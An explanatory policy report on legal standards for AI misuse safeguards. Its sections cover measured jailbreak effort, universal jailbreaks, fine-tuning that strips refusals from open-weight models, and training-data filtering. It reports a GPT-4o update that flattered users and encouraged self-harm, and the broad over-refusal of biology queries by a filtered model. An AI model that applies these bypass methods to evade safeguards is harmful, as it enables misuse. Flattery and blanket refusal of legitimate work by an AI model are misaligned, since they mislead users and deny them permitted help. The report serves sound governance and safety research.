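# When safeguards against a dangerous AI capability should legally count as effective

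## What would it mean for a safeguard to be legally effective?

Companies that develop advanced AI models use safeguards, which are measures built into or around the models to stop people from using them for certain harmful ends. Most of this work is still voluntary, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026), but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into legal duties, and some of those duties depend on whether a safeguard works. One example is an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026 according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). But nobody has settled what "works" means. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports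 that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

### Capabilities, safeguards and the ways they fail

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would help cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators have mostly defined the danger by the number of people killed or injured and the financial damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, addresses "catastrophic risk", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises as death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The July 2026 text of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), used nearly the same figures, though the bill has since been revised. A sexual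 image of one person falls far below these thresholds, but the EU still bans the systems that make such images. What counts as dangerous is therefore partly a legal choice, and the same safeguard may have to satisfy more than one definition.

A model-level safeguard is a measure in the model, or in the service around it, that stops users from drawing on a dangerous capability. There are three main kinds:

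- Filtering the training data means removing hazardous material before the model learns from it. This limits what the model knows, at some cost to legitimate science, though users can sometimes supply the missing knowledge themselves.
- Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline certain requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, current methods change the model's surface behaviour and leave the underlying capability where it was.
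- Filters on inputs and outputs are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read what the user writes and what the model answers, and block what looks harmful. They use extra computing, and they produce false refusals, meaning legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks.

Safeguards fail in three ways, one of which is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, where a single jailbreak works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain, because a person with a long project needs many answers.

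Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which can add abilities or remove safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo refusal training.

Open weights are the numerical parameters of a model that its developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals with very little computing power. They also do not have to run the developer's filters.

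Testers measure a safeguard's strength in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a given test that get past the safeguard. Expert effort to breach is the number of hours skilled testers need to find a working universal jailbreak. Both figures depend heavily on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker, who studies a particular safeguard and changes methods until one works, will usually do far better than a fixed list of known tricks. The figures also depend on seemingly minor definitions. For example, the testing organisation FAR.AI doesn't require a universal jailbreak to succeed on nearly all harmful requests in a domain, only on more than three quarters of them.

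In a statute, "effective" has to mean something like "resists enough, against a stated kind of attacker, for long enough". No safeguard on a capable model would qualify if the word meant "never fails", since Bengio and colleagues find that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from giving even well-known and overtly harmful kinds of help. How much resistance is enough depends on the legal consequences of finding a safeguard effective.

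### What hangs on the finding

A finding that a safeguard is effective can lift a ban. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that, under the new EU rules, providers may not place AI systems on the market without adequate technical safeguards against creating the banned material. If an authority wrongly finds the safeguards adequate, the mistake harms the people in the pictures, though the authority can still order the product off the market later. If it wrongly finds them inadequate, an ordinary image generator with mostly innocent users is taken off the market.

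A finding that safeguards are effective can also permit a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Senate, would set up a licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A mistaken approval is the most serious error here, because it could lead to mass casualties, and if the developer publishes the weights, no later order can recall them. A mistaken refusal delays the release and loses any good the model would have done in the meantime, but the regulator can correct it the following month.

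In a negligence case, the court looks at the safeguard after somebody has already been harmed. The claim alleges that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to place a duty of care on AI firms, and the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care". If the court misjudges the safeguard, either the victim goes without compensation or the developer pays for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. Over time, such rulings also shape what developers think they can do without being held liable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that in one proposed framework, liability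 for severe harms would give the other duties consequences, but the framework includes it only as a single principle with no workable standard.

Finally, a finding that its safeguards are effective can spare a company a fine. Breaching the EU ban can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Legal systems generally require clear rules and firm proof before imposing a punishment such as a fine. Fining a company that took every known precaution seems unfair in a way that making it wait for a licence does not.

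Suppose wrongly judging a safeguard effective would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly judging it ineffective, which is not an absurd ratio for a model that could help with a biological weapon. To minimise expected harm, a decision-maker should then accept the safeguard only if the chance that it is inadequate is below 1 in 100. When the two errors are equally harmful, as they roughly are when a court decides which of two parties bears a loss, the threshold rises to 1 in 2, which is close to the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". Nobody can accurately quantify all of these harms, but a safeguard should need stronger evidence when wrongly accepting it would do more harm. The same safeguard, on the same evidence, could therefore reasonably be enough to defeat a negligence claim but not to obtain a licence.

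### Measures, results and process

The word "effective" is also ambiguous because a law can test the measures a developer has taken, the result those measures achieve, or the process the developer used to choose and check them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Its rules against theft of a model's weights use a test of measures. An appendix lists the security measures, and a company that leaves one out must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective. This test is easy to apply because an inspector can see whether a measure is in place, but a company can pass it with a measure that works badly.

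For safeguards against misuse, the same Code sets a standard based on results. It requires safety measures to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account the developer's release strategy. This standard comes closest to what the public presumably cares about. But it depends on how "sufficiently" is read, and the measure does not specify an attacker, a test or a numerical threshold.

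SB 53 is mainly about process. Its text, in the copy hosted by Counsel Stack, lists what a large developer's published safety framework has to cover, including how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding to deploy a model and how it uses third parties to assess their "effectiveness". The clauses treat adequacy and effectiveness as topics for the developer to address. Under these clauses alone, a company could follow its own framework to the letter and still have filters that can be bypassed in an afternoon.

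Process tests stay current when techniques change, whereas a list of measures can be out of date within a year. A regulator can apply process tests without running a laboratory, and the tests leave records that a court can use later. But passing a process test doesn't by itself show that a safeguard works, and a law that calls a safeguard "effective" on the basis of such a test encourages people to think that it has been shown to work.

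### The risk floor

A law that judges safeguards by their results still has to set the level of protection it requires. One way to do this is to look at what other developers achieve. Rules that call for the "state of the art", meaning the level of protection that advanced, proven practice has reached at a given date, work more or less like this. The advantage of this approach is that it requires only what somebody has already shown to be possible.

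A standard that compares a developer with its peers does not contain a risk floor, which is a minimum level of protection without which an activity is not allowed, even if nobody can do better. The comparison can only show whether a developer's safeguards are better or worse than its peers', and all of them may be inadequate.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) attacked four leading models under identical conditions. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 for the weakest model to more than $14,000 for the two strongest. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. By that standard, the developer of the $58 model looks negligent. If the developers of the two strongest models had not invested in their defences, the same model would have looked ordinary, but a jailbreak would still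 have cost an estimated $58. FAR.AI states that meeting its standard does not certify a model as secure.

Peer comparison also fails to account for how dangerous the underlying capability is. If every model gets better at biology in the same year and every filter stays the same, the ranking doesn't change but the danger increases. To address this, GovAI's report recommends that safeguard requirements strengthen as a model's help with biological misuse increases.

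Some comparisons can even lower the standard a developer must meet. The Commission's Code exempts a model from its rules against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But it also means that one developer can relieve others of a duty by publishing a powerful model.

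The Code also contains something close to a true minimum standard. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) are acceptable. Otherwise they have to hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it until the risks are acceptable. They can't use what rivals are doing to justify proceeding. But each developer decides how strict its own criteria for "acceptable" are. It has to justify them and add a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the chance that someone circumvents the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that company safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in sectors such as aviation and nuclear power.

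Floors have drawbacks too. Someone has to pick a number for a risk that no one can measure well, and a strict number may amount to a prohibition. Supporters of a floor would reply that some capabilities should be prohibited until safeguards improve. That reply seems hard to dismiss for help with mass-casualty weapons, but it is much less obviously right for capabilities whose worst outcome is smaller and reversible.

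### Three invented cases

The three cases below, including their figures, are invented. They involve the same developer and the same model, which works with text and images. Without safeguards, the model would give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, and would turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image.

In case A, the model is hosted: it runs on the developer's own or contracted computers, and users can reach it only through a service. It has refusal training and filters on its inputs and outputs. Skilled testers need 40 hours to breach these safeguards with a universal jailbreak. The developer can monitor traffic, close accounts, fix weaknesses it learns of and, if necessary, shut the model down.

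In case B, the developer sells the same model but also offers a fine-tuning service. Customers send in their own training examples and get back a private version, which still runs on the developer's computers. The Frontier Model Forum describes controls that a developer could use here, such as screening customers, scanning the training examples for harmful patterns, and comparing the model's safety before and after fine-tuning. However, the 40-hour figure applies to the unaltered model and is little evidence about the customers' versions. For situations like this, GovAI recommends that developers report the adequacy of safeguards for each major way they offer a model, rather than once per model.

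In case C the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download them and remove the refusals for about $200 of computing. The filters from case A were part of the service, so they don't apply when a person runs the model at home. That person also has no account, so the developer can't cut off their access by closing one.

Comparing cases A and C by price probably understates the difference between them. At, say, $150 an hour, the 40 hours of skilled work needed to jailbreak the hosted model would cost $6,000, or 30 times the $200 price of stripping the safeguards from the published model. But a jailbreak stops working when the developer finds and fixes the weakness, and the attempts may give the attacker away before the 40 hours are up. An altered copy of the published model keeps working indefinitely, and the person who paid for it can share it for free.

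## How long do safeguards hold on models that the developer hosts?

The 40 hours in case A is invented, but it is within the range that testers have measured on the best-protected hosted models. Testers get past the safeguards on poorly protected ones in a few minutes. The difference comes mostly from how much the developer has invested in layers of protection around the model and how the developer responds when a layer fails.

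### What happens to a harmful request

Suppose a user asks a hosted model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. An input filter checks the request first and may block it. If it doesn't, the model may still refuse because it was trained to. If the model begins to answer, an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output filter, built at the AI company Anthropic, that scores the answer again after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold.

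When the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, flag a request about hacking or biology, the service passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic reports in the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) that, as a result, Fable 5 does about as well on cyber tasks as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

Account checks let a developer apply different safeguards to different users. OpenAI makes its GPT-6 Astra model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Developers can also loosen the rules for people they trust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as versions of one model with different levels of safeguards. For the previous pair, only a small number of partners working on cyber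 defence got the version with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The developer monitors past conversations for patterns of misuse and can ban the people behind them. When somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer retrains a filter or the model itself, then reruns old jailbreaks to check that they still fail. OpenAI has a round-the-clock programme for responding to new findings, and Anthropic was setting up a similar team in June 2026.

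Layers help most when they fail on different inputs. If each of two filters missed 1 attack in 10 and the misses were unrelated, only 1 attack in 100 would get past both. If the same attacks get past both filters, the second adds nothing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. A probe, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute, tended to make different mistakes from a separate filter. Combining the two stopped more attacks than combining two separate filters, even though the two filters used more compute.

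### What the British government's testers found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers models released up to October 2025. The Institute's red team (testers who act as attackers) works with the leading companies. The team records how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak that draws out forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It has found such a jailbreak for every system it has tested.

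The headline result comes from tests of two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first system. Breaching the second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak, roughly a 40-fold increase in expert effort. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer, and cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

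The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents the 40-fold gap between the two systems as an improvement "between model generations". That is a little generous, because the Institute identifies them only as leading systems, and elsewhere in the same report it finds very large differences between recent models from different companies. Some of the gap could therefore reflect a difference between two developers. The gap is good evidence that much stronger safeguards are possible, but weaker evidence of how fast the industry is improving.

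The protection is also much stronger for some kinds of harm than others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's red-teaming, describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers often build a filter for one category and rely on refusal training for the rest. Some categories are also easier to defend because they have fewer legitimate uses. Even within a protected category, the Institute found requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

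More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. The Institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort a developer puts into them.

Since then, the Institute's published results have been less systematic. The Institute says its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to a universal jailbreak, and led to fixes. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had taken about six hours to get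 hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is close to the earlier figures for biology, which suggests that at least one developer had extended serious protection to a second domain. The comparison is loose, though, because the tests may not have used the same standard of success.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how one family of safeguards has performed over time. Sharma and colleagues trained input and output filters on examples that an AI model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. They then invited 405 people, including some experienced red-teamers, to break a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

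The participants spent more than 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The researchers traced one apparent success to a bug in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged the response.

The filters in that trial were a prototype that refused far more legitimate requests than the later version. The later version, which Anthropic could plausibly have deployed, faced only automated attacks about chemical weapons. The model refused over 95% of these jailbreak attempts with the filters and 14% without them.

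Cunningham and colleagues later tested filters of this first design again, and this time people broke them. The researchers then tested three replacements, using eight target questions instead of ten. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it does so for all eight.

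| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design: separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
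| Final system: probe first, then probe and filter together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers reported that the four universal jailbreaks against the first design took an average of 27 hours to find. The one against the second design took 100 hours. Testers attacked the final system for about 1,736 hours and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

These figures point towards real improvement, but the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent (they aren't quite), there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The absence of universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence, since the first design's rate predicts only about one in that many attempts. The third row also shows that a paid programme can miss universal jailbreaks.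 Nobody in the programme found one for that system, but expert red-teamers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A breach may also give the attacker less than it seems to, because a jailbreak can make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard science questions with two jailbreaks of the kind that had beaten the older filters. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between those two scores worried them because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

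### What the protection costs

Sharma and colleagues' deployable filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The final 2026 system refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic, which ended on 1 January 2026. Its computing cost of 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the older filters' cost, not the model's. If those filters still added about 24% to the running cost, the new system would add less than 1%, and a large developer would find it difficult to argue that it can't afford good filters.

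An average over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused, however. Most people never ask about virology, so a filter can block nearly every virologist and still have a tiny overall refusal rate. Something close to this happened with Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August 2026 the company retrained the filter, and the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Ordinary health questions mostly got through after that, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not, and Anthropic accepts that the model is still not usable for professional biology research.

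Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls this zone a "safety margin". A wider margin means that a jailbreak has to go further before it reaches anything dangerous, so a developer can make a safeguard more robust by refusing more harmless requests. Two safeguards that take experts the same effort to breach may therefore differ greatly in quality if one of them refuses harmless requests from a whole profession.

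### The leading models in the second half of 2026

The best side-by-side comparison is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which covers the four models whose hundredfold range in cost came up earlier. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested them with 1,000 jailbreaks that combined known techniques at random and 500 that experts assembled, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber harms. None of the jailbreaks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert ones were universal in at least one domain. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random jailbreaks and 231 of the expert ones were.

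Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses. The clean results for the two strongest models therefore show only that they resist known attacks. The omission hardly matters for the two weaker models, because known attacks already work on them.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, measure refusal training more than the full set of safeguard layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company runs its jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the model in service, and that attacker models wrote the fixed test prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the cyber tests used prompts of that kind, the comparison makes the older model look worse than it would against fresh attacks. OpenAI also added prompts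 from an attacker model that played no part in Astra's training, and Astra still refused at high rates.

Even 91.5% would be weak protection on its own. An attacker with ten independent tries, each with an 8.5% chance, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence clearly helps attackers. In a November 2025 update to an earlier edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues found that sophisticated attackers given ten tries got past safeguards about half the time. OpenAI's card also includes a test that gives adaptive attackers several attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

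Developers protect most strongly against biological weapons misuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic now take protection against cyber misuse seriously too. In FAR.AI's tests, their models' safeguards also held against chemical, nuclear and explosive requests. Outside these areas, protection is often weak even at the best developers, and the hours measured for biology don't show how long safeguards would hold against, for example, requests for sexual images of real people. At weaker developers, protection is patchy in every domain. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the other domains stayed as vulnerable or became more so.

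### Do safeguards degrade?

When people say a safeguard degrades, they mean that attackers learn how to get past the filter while the filter stays the same. Someone finds a weakness, others share it, and eventually a program can search for variations with little human skill. The 10-minute breach in the Institute's tests was an example, since the expert only had to look up a weakness that others had already published.

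In the first trial of Constitutional Classifiers, thousands of hours of attack produced no universal jailbreak, but later testers found four. Part of this change probably came from looser filters, which would have been easier to break even if attackers had learned nothing, rather than from decay. The first trial used an over-cautious prototype, whereas Cunningham and colleagues set their filters to refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

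A developer that maintains a safeguard can restore it after someone finds a way around it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic then suspended access for everyone. The company trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. According to Anthropic, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

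People disagree about how serious the original failure was. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have extracted useful information about hacking, chemistry and explosives, though an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the hacker's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. Anthropic found that several weaker models could also identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and it places the reported jailbreaks inside the safety margin. The company has an obvious interest in that reading. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak a few weeks later gives it some independent support, although the test used no adaptive attacks and the lack of a universal jailbreak does not rule out narrower ones.

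Patches don't completely restore a safeguard. Timm and colleagues observe that developers patch jailbreaks that circulate widely, so copying a public one word for word tends to fail, but the same idea often still works in a new form. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them, but their examples are corrupted training data and harmful fine-tuning, so this is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks of hosted models.

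The evidence doesn't show that well-maintained safeguards on hosted models have become less effective overall. The time experts needed to break them rose from minutes to hours by 2025, and was still about six hours in the Institute's reported test of May 2026, even though attackers had better automated tools by then. Defenders at two or three companies have roughly kept pace with attackers, and at times have been ahead, but they still can't reliably stop a determined expert team. There is no comparable reason for optimism about safeguards that nobody maintains.

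How long a safeguard holds depends on how quickly the developer repairs it as well as how many hours it takes to break. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak 30 days after each repair. If the developer notices at once and repairs the weakness in 3 days, the model is open to attack about 9% of the time. If each repair takes 18 days, as long as the export controls on Fable 5 lasted, the share rises to almost 38%, unless the developer suspends the service, as Anthropic did. A jailbreak kept secret leaves the model open for longer, because the developer doesn't begin the repair until monitoring detects the misuse.

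The harm from a breach also changes with time. Anthropic's proposed draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives a breach a lower score when widely available tools can already do the same thing, so a jailbreak that would have been severe one year may score zero a few years later. The UK AI Security Institute says that because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, safeguards on the leading models mainly give others time to prepare. According to the Institute's report, open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. A hosted safeguard that held that long would have covered much of the period when the capability was available only from the hosted model.

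## Can safeguards survive fine-tuning and the release of weights?

A hosted model's safeguards can withstand hours of expert attack partly because the developer runs the model and fixes them when they fail. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model and choose which protections to keep. Fine-tuning services raise a milder version of this problem, since customers change the model but the developer still runs it. A safeguard has a chance of surviving on a published model only if it is built into the weights and is hard to train away.

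### What does not travel with the weights

As in case C, a published model runs without the developer's filters and account controls, and the developer can't monitor conversations with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes even filters released with the weights as trivial to disable.

The developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are published. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, that model had over 3 million downloads a month from a single site. Licence terms do not solve this problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to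 allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

These measures still do some good. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, filters that a developer releases alongside a model can prevent accidents and stop unskilled users, and halting downloads can slow a model's spread. But a law concerned with determined attackers should give these measures very little credit.

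### Refusing and not knowing

Refusal training leaves the underlying capability in place. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous may still be able to explain it, and someone who has the weights can get it to do so with a little more training. If the training data left out the relevant biology, the attacker has to find the right material and train the model on it, which takes expertise as well as computing power.

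As Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a capability is extremely hard to remove once it exists in a model. Researchers have tried to do so with "unlearning", further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have repeatedly undone unlearning within dozens of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

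*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine forms of tampering. Every model, including five to which researchers had added special defences, lost its safeguards to at least one form while keeping at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. On a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1, all 21 ended above 0.74.

People who invent defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack them, the best last several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues. A regulator therefore has good reason to distrust a tamper test if the developer of the defence is the only one who has run it.

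### How long ignorance lasts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that had never learned the dangerous material. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered out documents about risky biology. The strictest filter removed every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

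The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored about the same as random guessing on one form of test about biological threats. The team then fine-tuned them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training.

Filtering also withstood fine-tuning that was not meant to undo it. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the excluded material, but it quickly eroded a leading safeguard of the kind that developers add later. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm and may not notice that they have damaged a safeguard.

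Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A second safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

It isn't clear how much such a model would help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search better than novices, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may also make poorer use of its sources. They know of no test of this on large models.

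O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps is also modest in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. The text may be the bigger obstacle, because the research datasets and tests that O'Brien and colleagues drew on cost over $200,000 to make and contain only a fairly harmless stand-in for the text an attacker would need.

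O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but does little against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They studied only text, and their result may not carry over to sexual images of real people, because making such images probably depends more on a general skill at depicting people than on rare facts.

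### Newer ways to keep a model ignorant

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better as models grew, and token filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method.

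In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. With a model of about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to restore performance on medical papers to that of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This advantage was about 20-fold at this size but threefold in the smallest model, so it may grow further with model size. But 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on.

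In those experiments, filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million. The two teams used different subjects, filters and definitions of recovery, so the figures don't contradict each other. But they show that a phrase like "resistant to fine-tuning" would mean little in a statute that didn't specify the test.

Other researchers are trying to control where knowledge sits in a model or how easily it can return. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes steering a chosen subject into one part of the network during training and then deleting that part. Maiwald and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because the developer can keep the complete version for trusted users. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, alter a finished model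 so that later training on a forbidden subject has little effect on the parts it would need to change. They report that their method resists such training better than earlier unlearning methods, but defences in this field have often failed when outsiders attacked them.

Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments are less encouraging. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. Even for the largest model, the computing cost about $80, not counting the work of assembling the data. This matters because developers of specialised biology models typically publish the weights and have preferred filtering as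 their safeguard.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it very quickly. It also argues that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came more from the technical form of the weights than from missing knowledge. Its attacks on those models ran for only a few hundred steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, so that dispute remains open. But the proof already means that a developer can't establish tamper resistance by listing what it filtered out, so somebody has to test the model by attacking it.

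### Testing a model with its safeguards off

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model until its refusal rate was close to zero, which left its general abilities intact. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

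The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the model scored slightly above o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one test and below it on the others. The two scored about the same on a set of outside tests. The hacking scores hardly changed. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

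The study also suggests that partial filtering of training data may do little to limit a model's ability in biology. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability.

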